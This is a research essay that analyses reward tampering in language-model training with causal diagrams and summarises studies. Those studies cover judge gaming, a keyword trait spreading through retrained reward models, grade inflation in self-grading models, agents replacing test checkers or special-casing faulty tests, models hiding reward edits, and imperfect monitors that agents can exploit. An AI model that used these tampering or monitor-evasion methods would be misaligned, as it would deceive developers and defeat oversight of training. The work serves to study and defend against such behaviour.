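A person who scores responses has to read them first, which opens a path that the frozen network lacked. Ward, Everitt and colleagues analyze this case in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. With H for the rater's judgment and preferences and F for the feedback that serves as reward, the relevant arrows are:

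```
Y → H → F
Y → F
```

H lies on a directed path from the behavior to the feedback, so the criterion permits an incentive to influence it. Their examples involve different arrows, though. A rater may approve of a credible-sounding summary that omits the key points. This is gaming, because the summary exploits her standards without changing them. A recommender system that makes its users more emotional so that they click "like" more often has changed H. If the users count as the implemented reward function, and the developer expects their preferences to stay the same, this is reward function tampering.

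Adding a helper model that points out errors to the rater leaves the original path in place and adds a second one, Y → helper → H → F, so the agent may now gain from misleading the helper as well. The help may still make deception harder. Showing the rater an interpretation of the network's internal activations has a similar structure. Ward and colleagues argue that the internals then count as the decision, because training under a different feedback policy would change them but not how behavior follows from them. The agent may therefore gain from internals that mislead the interpreter.

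Two other proposals change the objective. Written out for one response, with y0 as some harmless baseline response and c as the size of a penalty, they look like this:

```
ordinary:         F(Y, H(Y))
impact penalty:   F(Y, H(Y)) − c·|H(Y) − H(y0)|
path-specific:    F(Y, H(y0))
```

The impact penalty discourages changes to the rater's preferences, but it also gives the agent a reason to prevent changes she would have made on her own. The path-specific objective scores the response as if the rater's preferences were those she would have had after the baseline. This removes the path through H, so the agent gains nothing by pushing her preferences in either direction. The objective is hard to apply in practice because a rater has to read a response to score it. A causal model of the rater would therefore have to predict H(y0), and the agent could exploit errors in that model. Ward and colleagues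 also note that path-specific objectives do not prevent echo chambers that form without any intent.

### Text that changes a judge

A language-model judge reads its instructions, the task and the response as one string. That makes it awkward to say where the reward function ends and its input begins. Suppose that a response contains a passage which shifts how the judge scores the rest. Let W_J be the judge's weights and I its instructions, and split the response into ordinary content c and the passage m. There are two ways to place m:

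```
as input:       Θ^R = (W_J, I)         Y → R
as function:    Θ^R = (W_J, I, m)      Y → Θ^R → R
```

On the first reading, the response never reaches Θ^R, so no reward function tampering can occur. An undeserved score is then either gaming or RF-input tampering, depending on what the judge is supposed to assess. If the response is the product, such as a poem, the judge sees all of it, and an undeserved score is gaming. If the response reports on something the judge cannot see, such as repairs to a program, a false report is RF-input tampering through the arrow into Θ^O, because it breaks the intended relationship between the state of the program and the observation.

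On the second reading, the developer expects to be the only one who sets the scoring criteria. The passage m violates that condition, so the same response counts as reward function tampering.

The 2021 definitions leave this choice to the analyst, but it affects what counts as a fix. Under the second reading, current-RF optimization scores c with the criteria that were in force before the response arrived, so the developer has to stop m from acting as instructions. Under the first reading, the function never changed, so current-RF optimization doesn't help and the developer needs a judge that scores such strings correctly.

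The first reading is better for most setups. The judge's weights and instructions stay the same for the next response, and a developer can test them on any string in advance, as the audits by Lyu and colleagues did. The second reading has no natural boundary, since even a well-argued opening paragraph changes how the judge processes the rest of the response. It fits better when a response's effect on the judge lasts beyond that response's own score. If a judge grades several responses in one context, or carries notes from one to the next, a passage in response i can change the score of response j, and Θ^R then has a parent among the agent's actions.

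In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges on labels from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard. Some judges gave a score directly and others reasoned first. The researchers then used the frozen judges to reward policies during reinforcement learning. With judges that did not reason, the training reward kept rising while the scores the gold standard gave the policies fell. With reasoning judges, even one of only 4 billion parameters, the gold standard's scores rose too. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge had agreed with the gold standard almost equally well on a fixed test set, so the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the difference.

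The high scores were misleading, because the policies had learned to decline the request and add text vouching for that decision. One of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini-2.0-flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Liu and colleagues had already included a rule against such outputs in their annotation prompt. On the input reading this is gaming, since the judges were frozen and saw everything. The result also weakens the common safeguard of checking a policy with a judge that had no part in its reward. The gold standard's scores never entered the policy's reward, but it had supplied the labels for the training judges, so a shared weakness is not very surprising. GPT-4.1 had supplied neither scores nor labels for training, yet it also favored these outputs.

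### A reward model retrained on the policy's outputs

Developers often collect comparisons of responses from the very model that they are training, and fit the next reward model to them. With π_k for the policy in round k and D_k for the comparisons of its responses, the diagram gains a path that a frozen model lacks:

```
π_k → samples → D_k → Θ^R_{k+1} → R^{k+1}
```

Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for an agent's influence on how its reward function is trained or updated, and count it as reward function tampering. No update credits a response with the rewards of later rounds, but a trait can still pass from one round to the next through this influence.

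Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a case of this in *Alignment Tampering*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that its better responses tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not, mostly on prompts with a common trigger phrase. The model then answered 5,120 prompts four times each, GPT-4.1 ranked the answers to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a comparison pair. In 41.2% of pairs only the preferred answer had the keyword, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. A survey of human raters gave similar figures (36.1% and 1.3%). When the content was otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the keyword in 79.4% of pairs. But a comparison records only which answer won, and the reward model trained on these pairs scored the keyword version higher in 76.9% of matched cases.

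Hahm and colleagues then optimized the policy with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that maximizes the reward model's score; DPO, which fits the policy to the comparisons directly; and best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Further tests distinguished two possible sources of the trait, the policy's own tendency to combine the keyword with quality and a reward model that had come to score answers higher for containing the keyword.

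| Test | Open route | Share of answers with the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO | both | 19.4% → 100% |
| best-of-N, from 1 to 16 | both | 20% → 60% |
| best-of-N with four independent reward models | the policy's tendency | rises, although all four models prefer answers without the keyword |
| best-of-N, keyword unrelated to quality | neither | no rise |
| PPO on clean models, using comparisons from the altered policy | the reward model | 10.0% → 21.4% (Qwen3-4B), 11.0% → 15.0% (Llama-3.2-3B) |

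The third row does not fit the path criterion well. If the keyword has no arrow to the reward, or one that lowers it, the agent gains nothing by using it. The keyword still becomes more common because this policy produces quality and the keyword together, so selecting for quality also selects for the keyword. The last row isolates the path through the retrained reward model. The effect there is real but much smaller, and the two policies in that row had no built-in link between keyword and quality to amplify it.

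When Hahm and colleagues repeated the retraining cycle, adding comparisons from the best policy so far, the keyword spread as before in the second and third iterations, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then nearly every new answer contained the word, so the comparisons no longer favored it. Gains in quality slowed as well. Three reward models designed to resist hacking showed the same trade-off between limiting the keyword and improving quality under PPO. With two of them, the keyword appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but win rates against the initial policy reached only 0.64 and 0.70. With the third, the win rate exceeded 0.9, but every answer contained the keyword.

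Hahm and colleagues distinguish their case from reward tampering because the influence on the reward model serves to reinforce a behavior, not to raise the reward. The 2021 definitions also suggest that it isn't tampering, since reward function tampering requires a broken condition, and here the raters judged honestly and the policy only answered questions. To count it as tampering, a developer would have to add a condition that no unwanted trait accompanies quality, which is hard to verify. The experiment also required a deliberately altered model. Hahm and colleagues say it remains open whether the effect arises in ordinary training, though skewed comparisons making up 5% of a mixed dataset were enough to amplify the keyword.

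The 2021 paper offers two designs that make the learning of a reward function *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the agent's actions do not change what the process is expected to learn. In the first, direct learning, the agent treats the intended function Θ^R_* as a fixed unknown and treats the user's data only as evidence about it. The designer must then specify how likely each piece of data is under each possible Θ^R_*. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula for this, where σ is the logistic function:

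```
P(y_w preferred to y_l)  =  σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )
```

The formula contains no term for the reason behind a preference, so skewed comparisons mislead a direct learner too.

The second design has the agent optimize the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed policy, π^safe, had supplied the data. For a language model, this means collecting the comparisons from a frozen model, which deletes the arrow from π_k to D_k. Everitt and colleagues show that, under their independence assumptions, the agent's only possible goal for the reward function is then to make it more informative about its counterfactual version. The result depends on π^safe actually being safe. In the keyword experiment, the skewed comparisons came from the initial model, before any reinforcement learning, so freezing that model as the data source would have preserved the skew.

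### Self-grades

The shortest path from action to reward arises when the agent writes the score. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, model this as an action with two parts, a response y and a grade g between 0 and 1, where the reward is simply g. Their path is:

```
a → g → reward
```

There is no separate reward function between the action and the score, so the agent has none to alter. If the grade is meant to measure the quality of y, inflating it is closest to RF-input tampering, with the agent producing the observation itself. Africa and Ting call this wireheading, an older term for taking control of one's own reward signal.

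Their theory starts from a decision process in which reward depends on observations. Assumption 1 says that some action a_w always yields the maximum reward of 1, that it is available in every state, and that honest actions yield at most r_task < 1 on average. Rewards in later steps count for less by a factor γ per step. Lemma 1 then compares the best achievable value after a_w with the best after an honest action a:

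```
Q(s, a_w)  =  1 + γ/(1 − γ)
Q(s, a)    ≤  r_task + γ/(1 − γ)

Q(s, a_w) − Q(s, a)  ≥  1 − r_task  >  0
```

The future terms are equal because an agent that acts honestly once can take a_w at every later step. The gap is therefore the difference in reward at a single step, whatever γ is. If honest work earns 0.2, the gap is at least 0.8. This result depends mainly on the assumption that a maximal grade is always available.

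The action a_w can be any response, even an excellent one, followed by a grade of 1, so the lemma doesn't imply that answers will be bad. In the diagram, y affects the reward only by informing the choice of g. Once the grade is always 1, the quality of y no longer affects the reward.

Africa and Ting tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: labeling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence news summaries, which they scored by word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE). Each run had 500 rounds of a basic policy-gradient algorithm, cycling through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

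| Condition | Does the model write a grade? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | external score |
| Honest | yes | external score; the grade has no effect |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts and the same two steps, an answer and then a grade g. They differed only in whether the diagram had an arrow from g to the reward.

On summarization with Llama, the Selfgrade reward quickly reached about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward. The arrow from g to the reward therefore adds 0.37, and the remaining 0.55 is overconfidence that the models show even when it is not rewarded.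 In the Honest condition, the reward does not depend on the grade given the answer, so the updates on the grade's tokens average out to zero, by the same algebra as for baselines. This makes the Honest condition a fair comparison.

The 0.37 difference may not come entirely from higher grades, because inflation also rises when accuracy falls. If accuracy in the Honest condition was close to Control's 0.20, roughly 0.15 of the difference comes from worse summaries and roughly 0.2 from more generous grading. The 0.55 is also partly an artifact of the scale, since a decent one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference. Selfgrade inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20, which Africa and Ting link to that task being less ambiguous. High accuracy also limits inflation. If a model gets a task right 80% of the time, inflation cannot exceed 0.2 even if the model gives itself full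 marks every time.

Llama mostly abandoned the task when its own grade was the reward, while Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic but also inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that sufficiently capable models may treat the task and the grade as additive sources of reward. In the Selfgrade condition, however, a correct answer increases the reward only while the grades still track correctness. Mistral may simply have kept an ability that its training did not erode.

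Africa and Ting note that models larger than those they tested might resist inflation or do it more subtly. They also note that models aware of their situation could inflate grades with no reward attached, for instance to influence whether developers deploy them. The experiment cannot detect this kind of inflation because its Honest condition removes only the arrow from grade to reward, and a model that cares about deployment would have another arrow from grade to deployment.

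Self-grading doesn't always have this result. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-32B on medical questions, with the current version of the model grading each answer against a list of criteria. On a harder set of questions graded by GPT-4.1, the score rose from 0.147 to 0.500, compared with 0.446 when a frozen copy of the original model graded the training answers. The model's agreement with physicians' grading did not decline.

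The difference lies in the arrows. A separate prompt elicits the grade, and only the answer's tokens receive updates, so the grade is a chance node and not a decision:

```
X ⇢ Y
X, Y, W_k → R          (W_k: the current weights, used as grader)
W_k → Y → R → W_{k+1}
```

Within a round the grader is fixed, like a frozen reward model, so an answer can exploit its flaws but can't change it. The grader changes between rounds as its weights are updated, but no update rewards an answer for making the next grader more lenient. The detailed criteria probably helped too, since they leave less room for a generous overall impression. The original Qwen3-32B was already a lenient grader, and gave its own answers 0.288 while GPT-4.1 gave them 0.147.

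### Weights within the agent's reach

All of these diagrams assume that the agent's tools cannot reach the scoring network. If developers store the network's weights in the workspace, an agent that can write to the file has the path A1 → Θ^R_2 → R, the same as for editable test files. Read access adds the information link Θ^R ⇢ A1. An agent that could run the reward model on its own drafts would see their scores before submitting one, which would make the model's flaws easier to find within a single episode.

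The evidence on this case is indirect because it concerns code and files, not weights. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable environments. Some then rewrote their own reward function in an environment they had not trained on, in fewer than 1% of attempts. Later training against such behavior did not eliminate it. The review calls the finding concerning but stresses that the sequence of environments was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues add that the reward function files played no part in the actual training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), by contrast, the model can write to the evaluation environment during reinforcement learning. The setup is meant to make reward hacking easy to study, and the paper does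 not claim that production systems work this way.

*PostTrainBench* (2026), which measures how well agents can post-train other language models, contains a closer parallel for read access. One agent, Kimi K2.5, read the evaluation files of a medical benchmark, extracted the themes and scoring criteria, and wrote training data to match them. The agent could use those criteria directly because they were plain text. To get the same information from a file of reward-model weights, an agent would have to run or analyze the model.

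## Graders and unit tests inside the agent's workspace

Agents routinely have tests in their workspace, because software projects usually keep tests next to the code, while reward-model weights in the workspace are still mostly hypothetical. The two-call diagram represented the test files with a single node, Θ^R. A real grader has more parts, and an agent may be able to change its score through any of them.

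### The parts of a grader

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes how it builds graders for training. An automated pipeline starts from a pull request, a proposed change to a software project, that the maintainers merged to fix a reported issue. It splits the change into a fix patch for the program and a test patch, then returns the project to its earlier state. A script runs the tests, which must fail before the fix and pass after it, and the script's pass or fail result is the reward.

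Such a script depends on several kinds of file and on a running process. The diagrams below are again constructions from the 2021 definitions. With A for the agent's actions over the whole episode, the file-level arrows are:

```
A → program, tests, expected, config, libraries, parser
program, tests, expected, config, libraries → process
process → log
log, parser → R
```

The top line covers every file the agent could write to if nobody prevented it. The other lines lead to the score. To place a node, an analyst can ask whether changing it alters what the program does or which programs score well.

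| Node | Contents | Place in the tampering model |
|---|---|---|
| program | the source files that the task is about | task state |
| tests | code that calls the program and checks the results | Θ^R |
| expected | correct outputs, and fixtures (data that tests load before they run) | Θ^R |
| config | which tests run, time limits, number of retries | Θ^R |
| libraries | outside code that the program and the tests both load | task state and Θ^R |
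| process | the program and the tests while they run | unclear until the analyst splits it |
| log | the text record of passes and failures | the reward function's input, or a value inside the function |
| parser | code that turns the log into a number | Θ^R |

Libraries fall on both sides. Upgrading one can be the correct fix for an issue, and it can also change how the test runner treats a failure. The log is ambiguous for a different reason, which is that its role depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the reward function:

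```
wide:      Θ^R = (tests, expected, config, libraries, parser)     input = program
narrow:    Θ^R = parser                                           input = log
```

With the narrow boundary, the tests and the process belong to Θ^O, and an agent that weakens a test commits RF-input tampering. With the wide boundary, the same edit is reward function tampering. The 2021 definitions leave the choice of boundary to the analyst, as they do for text that changes a judge. Other taxonomies have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates exploits of the evaluator from exploits of the environment, such as its tools, logs and tests, but a test suite in the workspace is part of both the evaluator and the environment.

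The wide boundary is usually the better choice. A developer can run the whole grader on any version of the program as often as she likes, so it fits the description of a reward function as something that takes concrete bits and answers any query. The wide boundary also gives current-RF optimization a simple meaning. Numbering the files as in the two-call diagram, the trainer scores the final program with the grader files from the start of the episode:

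```
without restoring:   R(S3; Θ^R_3)
with restoring:      R(S3; Θ^R_1)
```

In practice the trainer restores the original files before scoring, so edits to those files no longer have a path to R. Other paths may remain. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found that a benchmark that restores its listed test files may still rely on results produced where the agent can write.

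### When the grader runs the agent's code

Suppose the trainer restores every file except the program itself. One path remains:

```
A → program → process → log → R
```

In the file-level graph, an honest fix has to act through the arrow from the program to the test process, because the tests can only assess the program by running it. But the tests and the program usually run in the same process, and in languages such as Python, code can change other code in its process. The program can therefore affect how the tests behave while they run, even if every test file on disk is intact. The graph represents both the honest fix and this interference with the same arrow.

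Splitting the process into two nodes separates them. Let "outputs" be what the program returns on the test inputs, and let "checker" be the checking code as it exists in memory when it compares those outputs with the expected ones:

```
tests, program → outputs
tests, expected, config, program → checker
outputs, checker → log
```

Honest work follows the path program → outputs → log. The path program → checker → log has no honest use unless the project is itself a testing tool. The split also changes the classification, because the implemented reward function is whatever actually produces the reward. During scoring, that is the checker in memory, regardless of what the test files contain. An agent that alters the checker through its program has therefore tampered with the reward function, even though the file it used counts as task state.

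The finer graph also includes an arrow that the designer can remove, program → checker. The trainer can remove it by running the program in one process and making the comparison in a second process that loads nothing the agent wrote and receives only plain values. The path criterion then rules out an incentive on the checker. The file-level graph is the same for the old and new designs.

The separation is harder in real projects than in programming exercises, because tests there often call internal functions, inspect objects or replace parts of the program while it runs, all of which is easiest in a shared process. Like the original graph, the finer one can also miss paths of influence. Two processes may share a disk, a cache or an interpreter, and each of these could carry influence that "outputs" and "checker" do not show. Wherever an analyst stops splitting, she assumes that nothing below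 that level matters.

*Steering RL Training*, a write-up of a reward-hacking project, examines training when the diagram has an arrow from program to checker. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The environment scored each solution by calling a test function. In one version, code in the solution could replace that function. The prompt named the function but did not mention that it could be replaced. For every response, the researchers recorded whether the code passed the real tests, whether it supplied its own checker, and whether it passed that checker. They counted a response as a hack when its code passed its own checker but failed the real tests.

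Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. In every observed run with the flaw, hacks outnumbered correct answers after roughly 80 to 100 training steps. At the end of training (200 steps), 79% of responses were hacks, and another 14% were correct but replaced the checker anyway. A model trained without the flaw hacked about 0% of the time.

The 14% replaced the checker even though their programs were correct because the model cannot be sure in advance that a program is correct. If the program passes the real tests with probability p, leaving the checker alone gives an average reward of p and replacing it gives 1. Replacing it therefore gains 1 − p, and an optimal policy does it every time. The quality of the program then has no effect on the score, as when a model always grades itself 1. In some runs, correct answers with a replaced checker gave way to plain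 hacks toward the end, so the model was becoming less likely to answer correctly.

The researchers built the flaw on purpose and tested one small model. They argue that the flaw resembles mistakes people make when setting up coding environments, such as loading the test cases before the model's code. That seems plausible, but the experiment does not measure how common such mistakes are.

### Test edits that belong to the task

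Changing tests is ordinary work, so not every use of the arrow A → tests is tampering. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of commits by coding agents add or modify test files, compared with 13% of other commits. In the Qwen pipeline, each task comes from a change that included a test patch, so the people who fixed the issue changed tests too. If an issue asks a function to return an empty list where it used to raise an error, any old test that expects the error must be changed or removed.

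The arrow can therefore be part of the task, and the graph cannot show when it is. The designer has to say so through the intended-RF conditions. For test edits there are several candidates, and each has trouble with some episode:

| Condition | Correct fix that also updates an outdated test | Correct program plus a weakened test | Program special-cased to the tests, no edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits to listed test files | broken | broken | met |
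| The final program passes the original tests | broken | met | met |
| No weakening of a valid test | met | broken | met |

The condition in the bottom row gives the most sensible answers on edits, but it requires someone to decide which tests are valid, which a file comparison can't do. None of the conditions catches the special-cased program, because it affects the reward through its outputs and edits nothing. It still counts as gaming, and a designer who wants to exclude it needs a condition on the program itself.

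Published studies differ on which behavior involving tests counts as reward hacking or cheating. The policy in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) allows reading the tests but forbids changing, deleting or narrowing them whatever the outcome, so the paper's hacking rates include some episodes in which the submitted answer was correct. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives agents small Python tasks with five tests, one of which contradicts the specification. It counts an episode as cheating if the agent edited the test file, or if the agent's program passes the contradicting test after the original tests are restored. Gabor and colleagues classed one Gemini run as reward hacking because it modified the test script, although its solution was correct under the original script.

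Under the 2021 definition, as in the stricter studies, an edit that breaks a condition is tampering whether or not the agent gains from it. A rule against edits can therefore catch tampering that the agent had no incentive to commit, such as a needless edit when its program is already correct.

Some tests are wrong before an agent edits them. *The Verification Horizon* gives two examples from existing datasets. In one, the task is to fix an import that fails when an optional library is missing, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations. The diagram of that task has no arrow from the fixed import to the score. In the other, the expected output contains a typo, so a program with correct spelling fails. The Qwen Team also found that tasks a model never solved in repeated attempts were much more likely to be low quality. By the 1 − p calculation, an agent gains most from interfering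 with the grader on these tasks, so the incentive to edit a test tends to be strongest where the test is faulty.

The initial reward in the gridworld is also faulty, and the legitimate way to fix it is to visit the user. The coding equivalent is to report that a test looks wrong without changing it.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a pilot study, suggests that the instructions determine whether a model edits a faulty test or reports it. Qwen3.5-4B worked on small tasks in which one test contradicted another, so no program could pass both. When the prompt did not forbid test edits, 9 of 12 runs edited the contradictory test, declared the task done and disclosed the edit, sometimes describing it as a typo correction. When the prompt forbade edits and asked the model to say so if the tests could not all pass, all 12 runs reported failure. With the ban but without that request, 4 of 12 runs declared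 the task done, again with disclosure. Half of those last runs were also under added pressure, and 12 runs per prompt is a small sample. The nine edits under the first prompt are hard to call tampering, because no stated rule prohibited them.

Ghosh then tested larger models on impossible tasks, whose visible tests no program can pass while following the specification, so that every pass is a cheat by construction. On 60 such tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22. One added sentence in the system prompt reduced this on the same tasks:

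| Added sentence | Cheats out of 60 |
|---|---|
| none | 22 |
| an AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| a person will review the work | 6 |
| the session is recorded | 6 |
| do not special-case tests | 1 |

All four reductions were statistically significant, and honest passes on the solvable tasks did not fall measurably. A notice about review could add a path from the agent's actions through the reviewer to some consequence. The plain rule against special-casing adds no path, yet it had the largest effect. An influence diagram does not predict this, because the tests, the score and the arrows between them were the same in every row. The model's behavior changed because it had learned to follow stated rules, at least some of the time. Designers therefore have reason to put the intended-RF conditions in the prompt as well as in the analysis.

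### How often agents interfere with the grader

*The Verification Horizon* gives the most detailed figures for repository-level training tasks, based on an automated review of episodes by a Qwen-Turbo model. The table shows the categories of behavior that act on the grader or exploit it. Of all episodes, 59.99% passed.

| Behavior | Where it acts | Share of episodes | Pass rate in those episodes |
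|---|---|---|---|
| Test-oracle tampering: changing tests, fixtures or expected outputs, or skipping tests | tests, expected | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering: changing runner settings, library versions, time limits or test selection | config, libraries | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | program → outputs | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Choosing a patch by how the grader will probably behave | program | 8.78% | 56.39% |

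Episodes with these behaviors passed less often than average. The Qwen Team concludes that hardening the environment had reduced the advantage of known leaks. That may be right, but the pass rates do not establish it. A model is more likely to touch the tests when it is stuck, which happens more often on hard tasks. If the tasks behind the 8.25% would have passed only 30% of the time without the model changing the harness, a pass rate of 41% would mean that the changes raised it. The definition of an incentive compares the same situation with and without the agent's influence on a variable, but the table compares different situations.

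The shares also need careful interpretation because some of the behaviors the paper calls "hacking-susceptible" overlap with legitimate work. For example, an issue may ask for a change to a library version.

Agents running older models almost never edited the tests in the folder used by Gabor and colleagues, although they could. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex and Claude Code never modified the test files, and Gemini CLI did so in one run. On the nine problems whose tests reject correct answers, none of the three did. Claude Code did submit heuristic solutions, programs that work for many test cases without solving the problem in general, on 20.7% of the problems with sound tests. A May 2026 revision of the paper adds newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a different agent program. It finds no significant overall trend in hacking with release date, but a downward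 trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues caution that hacking may have moved to harder problems than those in their fixed set.

Ghosh's results with the Claude 5.5 models follow the same pattern. Without any added sentence, Sonnet passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5 of 180 and Haiku 2 of 120. Including the runs with the notice about an AI reviewer, all 55 cheats were programs written to fit the faulty test. The setup allowed test edits, but none of the cheats left an edited test file or a changed harness, so restoring the test files would not have prevented any of them.

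Fixed rules that examined file changes, logged commands and network use caught 27 of the 55 cheats, while a judge model that read the full record caught all of them. When a follow-up prompt asked for a final report, the models mentioned the special case for all 55 cheats. Without that prompt, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it for none of their 52.

These two studies use short exercises, in which the agent has little reason to do more than read the test files. Repository-level tasks may differ. According to Ghosh, frontier models often passed the tasks in ImpossibleBench, the benchmark that introduced impossible tasks of this kind, especially the repository-level ones. Their methods included modifying tests and redefining comparison operators. Redefining an operator affects the checker without changing any test file.

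### Interference learned in training

Experiments on this behavior in language models go back at least to 2024, when Denison and colleagues found that their models occasionally rewrote their own reward function. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), the model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%) and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. At a rate of 0.14%, about 137 cases would be expected, so chance does not explain the difference.

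The researchers told the models that they were in training and gave them a hidden place to plan. The models never trained in the environment with the editable reward, so the study measured how far a habit from earlier environments carried over, not how training would change their behavior if editing the reward function increased their reward.

*Steering RL Training* provides that second measurement, since the altered checker there actually determined the reward. Hacking rose to 79% without a preparatory series of environments. The two percentages measure different things, but together they suggest that a low rate before training is weak evidence about the rate after it.

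MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the question in production coding environments, the ones a developer uses to train its models. According to Ghosh's summary, reward hacks learned there can generalize to broader misbehavior. The influence diagram of a coding episode cannot represent this result, because the broader misbehavior has no path to that episode's reward and no update directly reinforces it. The misbehavior spreads because the same weights produce both kinds of behavior, much as the keyword spread when Hahm and colleagues selected for quality.

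Later work has borrowed their design. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) follows MacDiarmid and colleagues in two ways of acquainting a model with a flawed grader, by describing the flaw in the prompt or by training the model beforehand on synthetic documents about the test environment. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters then train for 500 steps on programming contest problems. A leaky evaluator supplies the reward, along with a small part for format, and a strict evaluator scores the same submissions for auditing only:

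```
program → leaky evaluator → R
program → strict evaluator
```

The strict evaluator has no arrow to R, so training does not reward exploiting its flaws. If it accepts only correct programs, the difference between its pass rate and that of the grader that sets the reward measures how much of the reward came from the leak. Few training setups allow this comparison, because a developer with a reliable strict evaluator would normally use it as the reward.

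### Monitors as part of the reward

A developer who can't block every path to the grader can make the reward depend on how the agent reached its result. Everitt and colleagues proposed history-based rewards, which depend on the entire sequence of actions and observations, to address RF-input tampering. They show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function exists that avoids the problem, since it can reward the agent only if it has followed that policy so far. They concede that nobody would use that function, because writing the policy directly would be easier.

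The trajectory monitor in *The Verification Horizon* is a practical relative. It checks the commands, network requests and file edits of each episode against a list of suspicious patterns, mostly ways of looking up the published fix, and reduces the reward when one matches. After each training interval, a reviewing agent reads new episodes and extends the list. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues:

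| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no suspicious pattern | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with a suspicious pattern | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes (sum) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell by almost eight points while the share of clean passes rose by twenty. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the run without it. But the monitor's list of shortcuts determines which passes count as clean, so passes that use a shortcut missing from the list look like an improvement.

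In the diagram, a monitor is one more part of Θ^R, with its own arrow from the agent's actions. Its errors then become something the agent can exploit. *Steering RL Training* tested this by adding a penalty, equal to the reward for a correct answer, whenever a monitor flagged a response as a hack. To simulate imperfect monitors, the researchers flipped some of the labels of a perfect one. For a monitor that is right with probability q, the expected rewards for a wrong program are:

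```
checker left alone:    0 − (1 − q)
checker replaced:      1 − q
gain from replacing:   2(1 − q)
```

The calculated gain from replacing the checker is zero with a perfect monitor, 0.2 with a 90% accurate one, and 0.6 with a 70% accurate one. In the experiment, hacking stayed at about 0% with the perfect monitor and averaged 15% across three runs with the 90% accurate monitor, one of which took up the hack. The calculation assumes monitor errors are random, but real monitors' errors are not. With a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, hacking stayed at 0% even though the probe was only 80% accurate. The researchers suspect it reacted to precursors of hacking, but they did not confirm this.

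Dropping flagged responses from training worked slightly less well than penalizing them. Even with a perfect monitor, hacking rose to 0.9%. Correct programs that also replaced the checker were not flagged, so they stayed in training and earned reward, which reinforced replacing the checker.

This kind of monitor works only if it runs outside the workspace. Everitt and colleagues point out that history-based rewards do not in general prevent reward function tampering, because the original function cannot penalize an agent that has already replaced it.

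## Reading the grader and editing it

"Access to the grader" can mean that an agent can see the test files, that it can change them, or both. These abilities add different arrows to the diagram. Let A stand for all of the agent's actions in an episode, S for the program, Θ^R_1 for the grader at the start and Θ^R_2 for the grader at scoring time. In a diagram constructed from the 2021 definitions, the arrows are:

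```
always:     A → S → R,   Θ^R_1 → Θ^R_2 → R
editing:    A → Θ^R_2
reading:    Θ^R_1 ⇢ A
```

Editing creates the path A → Θ^R_2 → R, so the path criterion permits an incentive to change the grader. Reading creates no such path, because the dotted arrow runs from Θ^R_1 to A and the agent's actions cannot affect Θ^R_1. The grader needs two nodes because a single node with arrows both to and from A would form a loop.

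Under the 2021 definitions, reading the grader is not reward function tampering, even when the designer forbids it. An agent that opens forbidden test files breaks the designer's condition, but tampering also requires influence on the implemented reward function, which reading leaves unchanged. If the agent then hard-codes the answers it has read, that is gaming, because the reward arrives through A → S → R, from an unaltered function with unaltered inputs.

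Knowing the reward function is not suspicious in itself. The tampering paper has one diagram for an agent that knows its reward function and another for an agent that does not. The second has no information link from Θ^R to the actions, so the agent has to learn about Θ^R from earlier states, actions and rewards. An agent in the corrected gridworld can safely know the reward function, because rewarding diamonds and penalizing rocks describes the task completely. But a test suite checks only some inputs, so an agent that knows which ones can pass without solving the task.

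### The value of reading

The path criterion cannot detect the effect of reading, but the value of information can. Written as a formula, it compares the best policies with and without the information link:

```
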